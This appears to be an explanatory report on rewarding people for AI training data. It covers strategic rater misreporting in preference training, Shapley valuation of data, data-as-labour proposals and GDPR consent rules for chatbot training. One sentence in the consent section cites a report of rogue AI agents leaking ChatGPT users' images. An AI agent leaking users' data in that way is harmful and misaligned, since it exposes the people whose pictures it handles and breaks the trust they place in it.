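Existing methods fail this test, as a simple example from the paper shows. Suppose Maya cares only about how detailed an answer is and Tom only about how warm it is. The company can train a model to give balanced answers, which score 1/2 for detail and 1/2 for warmth, or dry answers, which score 3/4 for detail and 0 for warmth. It estimates each person's preferences from their labels and picks the style with the higher total benefit. (The names and the two qualities are only illustrations.)

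| | Balanced answers | Dry answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's real benefit | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Tom's real benefit | 1/2 | 0 |
| Real total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Maya's benefit according to her false labels | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after her false labels | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the company chooses balanced answers. But Maya can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail by choosing the colder answer whenever two are equally detailed. The company then chooses dry answers, and her benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Tom gets nothing, and their real combined benefit falls from 1 to 3/4. Each of Maya's labels could look reasonable, and she would pass a self-consistency check.

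Removing every incentive for raters to misreport their preferences can greatly reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method that does this (a "strategyproof" method) will in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or a tenth with ten raters.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. Under the theorem, if a voting rule can choose among three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule must always pick the same voter's favourite. Suppose there are ten voters, and that voter's favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all ten. Picking her favourite gives a total of about 1 when nearly 10 was possible. This is a worst case, and a method that people could occasionally manipulate might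 do much better in practice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. The company estimates how much each rater values each quality, such as warmth, and takes the middle value across raters. Suppose three people's values for warmth are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.37 and the median is 0.4. If the first person pretends that hers is −5, the mean falls to −1.33 and the model would learn to avoid warmth, but the median stays at 0.4. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

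This makes honesty approximately the best choice for raters. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels each rater supplies, so quadrupling n roughly halves the maximum gain. The model also approaches the best possible one as the number of raters grows, provided each supplies enough labels.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The company has to know which qualities matter, and each person's benefit has to be a weighted sum of them. The company must also be able to adjust each quality independently, which isn't possible in Maya and Tom's case because more detail means less warmth. The method needs many labels from each identifiable person, so it suits a regular panel better than millions of users who each click once a month. A median also offers no protection if one person controls most of the accounts.

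Another approach is to use payments, which Sun and colleagues studied in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024). Kleine Buening and colleagues note that payment schemes often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss that their reports cause others. Maya's false labels cause Tom a loss of 1/2, so she would have to pay 1/2. That would leave her with 1/4, less than she gets by being honest.

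An honest person may have to pay too. Without Tom, the company would have chosen dry answers, so his honest labels leave Maya 1/4 worse off, and he owes that amount. The company could give everyone a fixed fee to cover such charges, but it would still have to work out how much money warm answers are worth to Tom. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

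A company can also learn whom to trust when people give feedback repeatedly. The method in Hao and Duan (2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, gradually identifies the most accurate person and adjusts how much each person's feedback counts, to encourage honesty. This makes sense when some people know more than others, but it is less suitable for matters of taste, where one person's preferences are no more accurate than another's. A company also can't use it to learn much about a user who rates only once.

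### What would rewards do to user ratings?

Paying users to rate answers would probably produce more ratings and could bring in people who rarely rate them now. That might reduce the influence of emotional conversations and of people with unusually strong feelings. But it would also attract people who care more about the money than about the answer.

Paying users per rating would encourage them to rush, as piece rates do for annotators. Yupp limited what users could earn by capping cash withdrawals, but a cap on each account also gives people a reason to open several accounts.

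Direct evidence on paying users for ratings is weaker than the evidence on training. None of the experiments above varied what users earned for a rating, so they can't show how many extra ratings a reward would buy or how much worse those ratings would be. Mason and Watts found that higher pay produced more work but not better work. But their participants were already working for pay. Ordinary users might respond differently, especially if payment made rating feel like a job instead of an occasional favour.

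How a company offers rewards could matter more than how large they are. If users choose which answers to rate, they can pick the ones that are quickest to rate. A company could instead ask a random sample of users about a randomly chosen answer, pay them the same whatever they say, and limit how often each person can take part. This would represent ordinary use better than relying on volunteers and make it harder to rate answers just for the money, but it wouldn't help users recognise a confidently stated mistake about a subject such as paracetamol.

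## What is one person's data worth, and could everyone be paid?

Paying a small random sample of users for their ratings would cost a developer little. Some economists and technologists have proposed going much further and paying everyone whose data helps to build AI.

### Labour or by-product?

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) write in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that technology companies treat users' data as capital that belongs to whoever collects it. They argue that companies should treat it at least partly as labour and pay the people who produce it. Two of them, Lanier and Weyl, count tagging a friend in a birthday photo and telling a voice assistant to skip a song as such work in their summary, *Should we treat data as labor?*.

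Lanier and Weyl describe the big platforms as monopsonists, meaning buyers with so little competition that they can keep the price of data low, even though they then get less of it. People who earn nothing for their data also have little reason to improve it. The rarity of heart reactions at Meta fits this description. Lanier and Weyl also hope that payments for data could replace some of the income and sense of purpose that people lose if AI takes over their jobs.

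The opposite view is that data is a by-product of using a service, and that the free service is already compensation for it. The economists Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, say that people get Gmail partly in exchange for the data they provide. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter would type the same words even if OpenAI never trained on them, and she gets an answer that cost OpenAI money to produce.

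ChatGPT users can turn off training on their data and keep the free service, so no one user gets the service in exchange for their data. The service may still be compensation for everyone's data together, if OpenAI can offer it free partly because most people leave training on. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on what the data is worth.

### Three ways to value a contribution

The average value of people's data is its total value divided by the number of people. The marginal value of one person's data is what a developer would lose by removing it and keeping everyone else's. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount a person's data adds across all the orders in which people could join the dataset.

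Suppose Anna and Ben each have a copy of the same recorded conversation, and Carla has a different recording. A developer would pay $60 for Anna's copy or Ben's, but no more than that for both. Carla's recording is worth another $60, so all three together are worth $120.

| Order of joining | Anna adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carla | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Anna, Carla, Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 |
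| Ben, Anna, Carla | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Ben, Carla, Anna | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Carla, Anna, Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Carla, Ben, Anna | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Shapley value (average) | $30 | $30 | $60 |

The average value is $40 per person, which gives Carla too little credit. By marginal value, Anna and Ben each get nothing, because the developer could delete either copy without losing anything. But it can't delete both without a loss, so $60 of the total is credited to nobody.

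*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula for the Shapley value of person i, where n is the number of people, S is any group that doesn't include i, |S| is the group's size and V is the value of a group's data:

φᵢ = sum over all S of: [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the people in S join before person i. For Anna, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for Ben alone, 1/6 for Carla alone and 1/3 for both:

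1/3 × $60 + 1/6 × $0 + 1/6 × $60 + 1/3 × $0 = $30

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to machine learning. They set three conditions for a fair valuation: data that never changes the result should get nothing, two people whose data always adds the same amount should get the same, and the value of a person's data across several tasks should equal the sum of its values for each task. Only the Shapley value meets all three, though its scale is left open, and a developer can set it so that the payments add up to the total to be paid out.

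They tested it by training a model to predict cancer in 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a medical database. Removing the patients with the highest values made the predictions worse, while removing those with the lowest values made them better. In a similar test with 22 health centres, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, so a scheme that based payments strictly on these values would have charged Nottingham. The values also depend on the task, the training method and who else is in the dataset, so the same medical record can be worth a lot to one project and nothing to another.

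A market won't necessarily pay a fair share. If Anna and Ben sell separately, the developer can play them off against each other until the price is close to zero, whereas together they can ask for up to $60. Paying by Shapley value also rewards cheating. If Anna registers a second copy of her data under a false name, there are three identical copies worth $20 each, and she gets $40 instead of $30.

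### Why one user hardly matters but all of them do

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Dividing $1 billion a year equally among them would give each about 83 cents, which is unlikely to change what anyone types. The same amount divided among 10,000 experts would give each $100,000, enough for 909 hours at Mercor's average rate of $110 an hour. That can persuade a chemist to spend about half a working year writing rubrics. Paying every user the $50 a month that Generation Lab once offered for phone activity would cost $720 billion a year.

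These are averages, and a typical user's marginal value is lower because many other people provide similar data. The difference depends on how quickly more data stops helping. Suppose all the users' data is worth about $1 billion a year. Its value could level off early, reaching half of the maximum with the first million users, or it could keep growing with the square root of the number of users.

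| | Value levels off early | Value grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Average per user | 83 cents | 83 cents |
| Added by the last user | 0.07 cents | 42 cents |
| Loss if half the users leave | $0.8 million | $293 million |
| Loss if everyone leaves | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Nobody outside the AI companies knows which curve better fits chats. Bajari and colleagues (2018) found evidence of both at Amazon. Its sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, but adding more products to a category barely helped. Under either curve, one user's departure costs the developer less than a dollar.

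Unusual data can be worth much more. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what happens to one person's Shapley value as the number of data owners, I, grows. Under their assumptions it is close to:

(owner's amount of data / average amount) × c × ln(I) / I

Here c measures how the owner's data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect the model. Increasing the number of owners from 1,000 to a million cuts the value of each owner's data by a factor of 500. If the data is just like everyone else's, c is zero and the owner gets only a smaller amount that the formula omits. One person's chats in a language that few other users write may therefore be worth more to a developer than the chats of thousands of people who ask for help with English emails.

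Calculating each user's exact share would take an impractical amount of computation. Three people can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 30 people can form more than a billion, and the developer would have to train a model on each. Researchers therefore estimate the value by sampling random orders in which people's data could be added. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 orders and small stand-in models. Ghorbani and Zou also stop adding people to an order once more data hardly changes the result, and assign zero value to everyone left in that order. *ANML* (2026) describes even these approximations as requiring a lot of computation for large-scale training. A developer could more realistically value large groups of users, such as everyone who writes in Welsh, and pay each member of a group the same amount.

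An answer is easier to attribute to the documents an AI search engine looked up to write it, because there are only a few of them. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) introduced a method for this that matched the accuracy of earlier ones while using up to nine times fewer resources. A publisher could collect a fee each time its article helps with an answer, but this wouldn't help someone whose chats were used to train a model.

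### What the large estimates measure

Some published estimates of what one person's data is worth run to thousands of dollars a year. Web3 Foundation's *The Hidden Price of Free* (2026) puts the commercial value of the average American's data at $6,563 a year. The foundation promotes technology meant to let people own their data, so it has an interest in a high figure.

The foundation started with 129 companies, including banks, insurers and phone networks, and estimated how much of their revenue depends on data about people. It then added an allowance for benefits that don't appear in the companies' accounts, such as training data for future models, and divided the total by the number of people whose data was involved, capped at the number of internet users. The result depends heavily on the foundation's assumptions about how much revenue to credit to data. Some published figures also seem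 to contain misprints, since the annual value for the UK and Europe appears as both $1,604 and $16,045.

The estimate for OpenAI alone is $17 per user worldwide and $52 in the United States. Surge AI has the highest estimate, $136,560, because it has very few users to divide its revenue by.

These figures are all averages based on revenue, before the companies pay for chips, electricity and staff. They don't measure what a company would lose if one person left, and the foundation says nobody is owed these amounts. The foundation also cites an estimate by Proton, which sells encrypted email, that the average American generates $1,605 a year in advertising value. That estimate measures what advertisers pay to reach people, which has little to do with what their chats are worth for training.

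### Data can be sold more than once

If one person eats a kilogram of rice, nobody else can eat it, but any number of companies can train on the same data. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, ask who should own data if that is so. Tesla could learn from Waymo's driving records as well as its own, and Waymo would still have them. In their simple model, the useful data available to a company is:

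D = αxY + (1 − α)x̃NY

Y is the data that the company's own customers generate, and x is the share of it that the company uses. NY is the data from other companies' customers, and x̃ is the share of that data the company can get. The weight α reflects how much more relevant its own data is. Suppose other companies' customers generate ten times as much data, α is 1/2 and the company uses all its own data. Then D is 0.5Y without sharing and 5.5Y with full sharing, or 11 times as much. If output is proportional to D to the power 0.1, the same workers produce 27% more.

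Companies that own data share too little of it because they fear helping their rivals. They also use more of it themselves than their customers would like. If consumers owned the data, they could weigh their privacy against the money and sell the data to several companies. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, consumer ownership often came close to the best possible outcome.

This is an argument for better AI and more competition, but consumers wouldn't necessarily get a windfall. Jones and Tonetti expect Tesla to charge more for its cars if it lost exclusive use of the data. By the same logic, OpenAI might offer less for free if users could sell the same chats to Google. The model also leaves out some harms, such as companies using data to charge certain customers more. And it assumes each consumer can protect their privacy by refusing to sell, which isn't true if other people's data reveals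 the same facts.

### How one person's sale lowers another's price

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, start from that problem. Suppose a company wants to predict what Dora and Ed will do, and their behaviour has a correlation of ρ (rho). In the simplest version of the model, a person's data removes half of the company's uncertainty about that person. Ed's data also removes a share ρ²/2 of its uncertainty about Dora. If Ed has already sold his data, Dora's removes only this much more:

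(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

The lowest price she would accept is this share multiplied by v, the value she puts on complete privacy. Suppose v is $200 for both of them. Buying only one person's data would cost the company $100.

| ρ² | Price for each when both sell | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $200 |
| 0.5 | $64 | $129 |
| 0.8 | $45 | $90 |

When ρ² is above about 0.72, it costs less to buy both people's data than to buy one person's.

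Low prices can lead people to sell when they would all be better off refusing. Suppose ρ² is 0.8, and complete knowledge of each person is worth $100 to the company. If Dora and Ed both sell, the company removes 62.5% of its uncertainty about each of them. That is worth $125 to the company, which pays $90 and makes a $35 profit. Dora and Ed each lose privacy they value at $125 and get $45, so each is $80 worse off.

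Dora still has no reason to hold out alone, because once Ed has sold, she has already lost $80 of privacy and the $45 exactly covers the rest. If both refused, neither would lose anything. The company would then have to offer each of them $100 to sell first, which it couldn't afford. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can steer people towards the outcome it prefers. They also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem.

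The harm depends on some people valuing their privacy highly and having data that resembles other people's. If Dora and Ed cared less about privacy, their data would still sell for little, but selling it would do more good than harm. The model fits advertising better than AI training, because an advertiser wants to predict what Dora will buy, while a chatbot developer mostly wants a better chatbot. But a chat about Ed's drinking reveals something about him even if he never uses the chatbot.

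Jones and Tonetti worry that companies share data too little, while Acemoglu and colleagues worry that people share it too much. Both can be right about different data. More hospitals should probably be able to train on the same X-rays, if patients agree, but that doesn't mean more companies should have the same shopping histories.

### Selling alone or bargaining together

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, surveyed 1,039 American workers and told some of them that employers could use records of their work to train AI. In that group, 70% supported an individual right to sell their own work data. The group was also less willing than the other workers to let AI developers train on their survey answers.

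The researchers' model suggests that this right could leave workers worse off. An employer that trains an AI system on records of its staff's work can get some of that work done even when a job is vacant, so the staff have less bargaining power over future wages. If each person sells their data separately, the employer pays only for what it adds to everyone else's, which is nothing when the data is identical, as with Anna and Ben. Each sale also improves the AI system and so weakens the other workers' position. If the workers own the data together, the employer gets none of it unless they all reach a deal, and both sides end up better off than without AI. The paper is preliminary, and its model assumes there are no conflicts within the group, although a junior employee and a star performer might disagree sharply about how to divide the money.

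Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues had already called for a data labour movement. Lanier and Weyl imagine data unions that could organise strikes and certify the quality of their members' data. Certification could be worth paying for because buyers find it hard to recognise careless or AI-written work. Lanier and Weyl also suggest a possible minimum data wage but leave open how it would work when people enjoy what they are doing.

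A strike by ordinary users would be difficult to organise and might achieve little. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites research showing that data strikes can make technology perform worse. But if the value of chats levels off early, as in the first case above, losing half its users would cost OpenAI less than $1 million in training value. The company would lose more from their cancelled subscriptions. A strike also wouldn't remove what a model has already learned, and people who don't join would still benefit if it succeeds.

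A small group with scarce knowledge has a better chance. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, got more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, according to Quartz. It had lawyers, could negotiate as one seller, and owned an archive that OpenAI couldn't easily replace. A few hundred specialist lawyers or speakers of a rare language might be able to do something similar on a smaller scale.

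### A levy or dividend

A government could avoid the problem of attribution by taxing AI companies and paying everyone the same amount. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" in 2019, and Noema's *Data As Labor* reported that a task force was working out what it might mean. According to Axios' *What does AI owe YOU?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that if AI creates trillions of dollars of wealth, the public should share in it, perhaps through higher taxes or a guaranteed income. A tax would also avoid the thousands of contract negotiations that President Trump, quoted in the same article, said payment for each use would require. He also objected that such payment would help China.

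A levy could also pay people who have never used a chatbot but whose old forum posts helped to train one. However, it would have to be large to matter to anyone. Giving $100 a year to 1.2 billion people would cost $120 billion a year. A levy of that size would have to be justified by how society should divide the gains from AI, and the amount each person's data contributed would be irrelevant.

An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) points out that proposals to treat data as property involve two claims, one to control over the data and one to a share of the wealth. A dividend meets only the second claim. If someone doesn't want a company to train on her medical questions, a dividend that is paid whether or not the company uses them gives her no way to prevent it.

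Acemoglu and colleagues consider a different kind of tax, on sales of data, which would discourage people from selling too much. The ideal tax would depend on how much each person's data reveals about others, which they admit is impractical, but they find that a single rate for everyone could help under some conditions. They also propose an intermediary that would alter Dora's data so that it no longer reveals anything about Ed, which seems easier to do with a table of purchases than with a conversation about him.

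### A regulated market for personal data

Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, make the case for a market with strict rules. Their paper, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, is mostly about advertising. They want large platforms to offer three versions of the same service:

| Version | What the user pays or gets | What the platform may do |
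|---|---|---|
| Default | Free | Process a minimum of data |
| Subsidised | Receives money or another benefit | Track the user more widely, within limits |
| Paid | Pays a fee | Collect no data and show no ads |

Regulators would ban trade in the most sensitive data and check that platforms present the choices neutrally. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2019 that personal data can't be "a tradeable commodity" because its protection is a fundamental right. Heidhues and colleagues reply that Europeans also have a right to move freely, yet a digger driver can agree to sit in a cab all day for wages, and labour law stops employers from abusing such agreements.

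The analogy shows that a fundamental right doesn't rule out every paid exchange, but it is weaker on what happens afterwards. The driver can quit and regain her freedom of movement the next day, but a person who regrets selling her data can't take back what the company has learned from it. Unlike the driver's work, a person's data can also reveal things about her neighbours.

The most useful part of the proposal for AI is the default that a platform must get permission before using people's data. The platform then has to offer something in return, as OpenAI does with its business customers but not with ordinary ChatGPT users. If regulators required the same default for everyone, developers would probably have to offer consumers something too.

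AI developers might not have to offer people much for their data. Heidhues and colleagues estimate that Google and Meta together earned roughly €30 billion to €45 billion of their 2024 profits in Europe. Giving all of it away would provide only about €67 to €100 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Advertisers keep needing new data because a search for flights is soon worthless, whereas a developer can keep using what a model has learned. And a developer that needs chats from only some of its users can buy them from those who ask for the least.

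Small companies would have trouble taking part, because they can't negotiate over a fraction of a cent with someone who visits their website once. Data intermediaries could negotiate for them, but EU law bars these intermediaries from profiting from the trade in data and bars people from delegating their privacy choices. The European Commission proposed loosening some of the rules on intermediaries in November 2025. Heidhues and colleagues think AI agents might eventually make such small decisions according to a person's instructions, though they admit that building such a market would be difficult.

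## When is consent to sharing data for a reward valid?

When a platform has to ask before using people's data, their agreement must also count as valid consent. *Explaining GDPR* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs when organisations may use information about identifiable people in Europe and what those people can demand. Under GDPR, consent has to be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. A reward mainly calls into question whether consent is freely given. Training an AI model makes the other three conditions hard to meet even when nobody is paid.

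### The four conditions and training data

Informed consent means that a person knows who will use her data and for what. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had to read 28 documents to work out how six American developers use people's chats, and found it difficult even as researchers. Clearer writing would help, but a company can't warn people of risks it hasn't foreseen. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) reports on a leak that few people could have imagined when they uploaded their pictures.

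Specific consent covers only the stated purpose, so a new purpose needs a new request. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can write letters, screen job applicants and look for flaws in software. Developers can at least ask separately about the steps they control, such as training, review by staff and publication. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, for example, Claude Code may ask users after a short satisfaction survey whether Anthropic can look at the session. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and can't train models on it.

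Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without a penalty. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their chat history. In Google's Gemini, one setting, Keep Activity, controls both. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning it off also disables the connection to Google Workspace and Gemini Agent, which carries out tasks in a browser. Someone who wants Gemini to search her email therefore has to let Google train on her chats. Google could store chats without training on them, even if some of these features need stored data.

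Revocable consent is the hardest to provide. Suppose Anna uses a chatbot from January to June, the developer trains a model on her chats in July, and she opts out in August. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after a person opts out. Deleting a chat can do more, since Anthropic says it won't use deleted conversations in future training. But neither opting out nor deleting chats removes anything from the model trained in July. Researchers are working on ways to make models "unlearn" particular data, but the surest method is to retrain the model without it, which could cost as much as training it the first time.

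Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make past use of the data unlawful, so withdrawal from training usually means only that the developer stops collecting and using more data. A developer that offers a reward should explain this before anyone accepts. Regulators can require more. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both the personal data they misused and the algorithms they built with it. None of the three was a large chatbot developer.

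### What happens if a user changes nothing?

Most people keep the settings they start with, so for ordinary users the default matters more than whether they have a choice. The table covers personal accounts, including paid ones. The ChatGPT details come mainly from a November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | On | New users choose at sign-up; the 2025 pop-up for existing users had training switched on | On for text; off for voice recordings, live video and shared screens |
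| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off training in the privacy settings | Turn off Keep Activity |
| Storage with training on | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Five years | 18 months, unless the user changes it |
| Storage with training off | The same; up to 30 days for temporary chats | 30 days | 72 hours |

All three have exceptions. OpenAI can keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google first disconnects the chat from the user's account, so it can't find the chat again when the user asks.

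Opting out also doesn't cover everything. If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if she has opted out. A Gemini user who sends feedback with Keep Activity off shares up to 24 hours of chats. Daybreak is an OpenAI programme that gives people access for sensitive security work. OpenAI may train on those sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the person has opted out.

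Barrett reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless people opt out. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among these, along with the three in the table.

### Anthropic's change in autumn 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they explicitly opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025), it asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow training. Business customers weren't affected. If users allowed training, Anthropic would store their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

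Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the deadline moved from 28 September to 8 October. After that date, people had to choose whether to allow training on their data before they could keep using Claude. They could refuse and still use the service, and they could change their choice later.

The weak point was the pop-up's design. It had a prominent Accept button and a smaller training switch already set to "on", according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Sets Sept. 28 Opt-Out Deadline to Train Claude on Consumer Chats*. Someone in a hurry could agree to five years of storage while thinking they were only accepting new terms. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Anthropic's approach was still more open than changing a policy without asking anyone, and setting the switch to "off" by default would have fixed its main fault.

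King and colleagues studied the May 2025 policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and updated their findings after Anthropic changed its policy. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and that four appeared to include children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

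These findings cover what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. A company that removes names without saying so would look worse in the study than it is.

The researchers object to the name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusal look selfish. They want lawmakers to require developers to ask before using people's data. Business customers already have that protection, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have offered them tokens and discounts in exchange for their data.

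### Legitimate interest, or why Europeans rarely get an offer

European law lets a company use personal data without consent on the basis of its "legitimate interests" if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for it, and doesn't override the rights of the people concerned. Those people can still object. King and colleagues found that every developer whose policy referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interests.

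Google cites legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on text chats, which it does unless the user opts out. For voice recordings and live video, it cites consent and trains only if the user opts in. A company that can rely on legitimate interests has little reason to pay for permission.

The reach of this argument is disputed. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model, depending on the case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts. But people tell chatbots things they might not post publicly. Under the GDPR, a company generally needs explicit consent or another special exception to use data about health, religion or sexuality. Developers can't easily separate this data from the rest, because someone who wants help with a letter to her manager may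 also mention that she has cancer.

### Rules on rewards and fees

The GDPR doesn't ban rewards for consent. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, companies can offer some incentives but must be able to prove that people could still choose freely. The same rules apply to discount schemes. *I told them forced consent was unlawful* (Hanff, 2026) describes how the regulator in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp 20 million kroner (€1.8 million) over forced consent in its loyalty club. Hanff, a privacy specialist, had warned the company five years earlier, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the fine is a closer precedent for rewards than most.

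More detailed guidance exists for "consent or pay", in which a website lets people accept personalised advertising, pay a fee or leave. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, says in *Consent or pay* (2025) that this can be lawful if people can consent freely. The website must ask separately for consent to uses unrelated to advertising. Someone who withdraws consent has no right to free service, so the website can make them choose again between paying and leaving. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a new data law.

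In 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that large platforms usually can't get valid consent to behavioural advertising if the only alternative is paying a fee. It suggested they add a free version without such advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, for letting users choose only between consenting and paying.

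This guidance applies to AI training only by analogy. A website can stop showing someone personalised adverts the day she withdraws consent, but a developer can't take her chats out of a finished model. Advertising also funds many free services, so a website that loses it has revenue to replace. One user's chats add so little to a model that a substantial fee for refusing would be hard to justify. Many chatbot users also pay already, and ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers have training on by default, as free users do.

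The analogy is most useful for judging discounts. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month, or $15 for people who allow training on their data. The company could equally call the $5 difference a reward for sharing data or a fee for privacy. If the service cost everyone $15 before the scheme began, calling it a fee is more honest.

California's privacy law lets businesses pay people for their data, or charge them different prices, if the payment or price difference is reasonably related to the data's value to the business. People have to opt in and can leave at any time, and the terms can't be unjust or coercive. A business can't make the offer unless it can give a good-faith estimate of the data's value and explain how it calculated the estimate.

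The state's regulations accept several methods of valuing data, including marginal and average value, and these can produce very different results. In the previous section's example of data whose value levels off early, the average was 83 cents a year per user, more than 1,000 times the marginal value. Neither would justify charging someone $60 a year for refusing to share data, so the rule could protect people from high privacy fees even without agreement on an exact value.

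It is less clear that the rule would apply to a developer training on chats it already holds. King and colleagues list six rights under Californian law, including the rights to delete personal data and to opt out of its sale, but none is a right to refuse to let the company that collected the data train on it.

### What do people accept for their data?

Small rewards can change what people disclose. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker describe an experiment with 3,108 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were signing up for free Bitcoin. The researchers asked them for friends' email addresses and offered a random half of the students a pizza to share. The offer roughly halved the proportion who protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses. Students who said they cared about privacy responded to the offer much like the others.

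The experiment is weaker evidence of how people value their own secrets, because a fellow student's email address is easy to find, the friends may have got some of the pizza, and most students gave real addresses even when they weren't offered any. But it is a good parallel for sharing chats and phone calls, because the students were trading something that belonged partly to other people.

The same study found that small inconveniences also affected students' choices. When students picked a digital wallet for their Bitcoin, many took the first one listed, even if it didn't suit their stated privacy preferences.

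People also ask for much more to give up privacy than they would pay to get it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name, then let them swap. About 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about 10% of those who started with the other card gave up $2 to become anonymous. In a 2019 survey by Winegar and Sunstein, the median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 a month to allow access to it.

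These numbers suggest that a developer that trains on users' data by default will get far more of it than one that has to buy permission, even if their users feel the same way about privacy. Low opt-out rates are therefore poor evidence that users are happy with the exchange. The numbers also don't establish a single "price of privacy".

Research on AI training is newer, and little of it tests what people would accept in exchange for their chats. Peukert and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free, after it released 25,000 images for commercial AI use. Photographers whose images were included became more likely to leave and uploaded less. The workers in Cullen, Li and Li's survey were similarly reluctant. Both results suggest that some people object once they understand how their data will be used, although photographers and employees may worry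 more about being replaced than about privacy.

People can also behave differently when they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Players who knew that their responses would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money. A developer that wants natural behaviour therefore has a reason to ask for consent once and then not remind people, which weakens consent.

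### Consenting for someone else

A reward usually goes to one person, but the data often describes several. The simplest case is an employer that enrols its programmers in Anthropic's Development Partner Program without asking them. Asking each employee might not make their consent valid. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to an employer's request, because employees may worry about what happens if they refuse. A better arrangement would let employees opt out individually without their manager knowing.

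Parents can also decide for their children. OpenAI lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account. That gives the family more control than a default nobody looks at, but a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot about her sexuality may not want a parent to decide whether the conversation is used for training.

The other person on a call may not know that it is being recorded. Neon now promises to check that everyone has agreed, while Google asks Gemini users to get permission before they record anyone in a live conversation and relies on them to do so.

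Pasted messages are probably the most common case and the hardest to control. Someone who pastes her sister's angry email into a chatbot to get help with a reply gives the company her sister's words. The GDPR exempts what people do with information in their purely personal lives, so the user probably hasn't broken it, but it does apply to the company, which never asked for the sister's consent. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its services, but the sister would have no reason to read it unless she suspected that her email had been shared.

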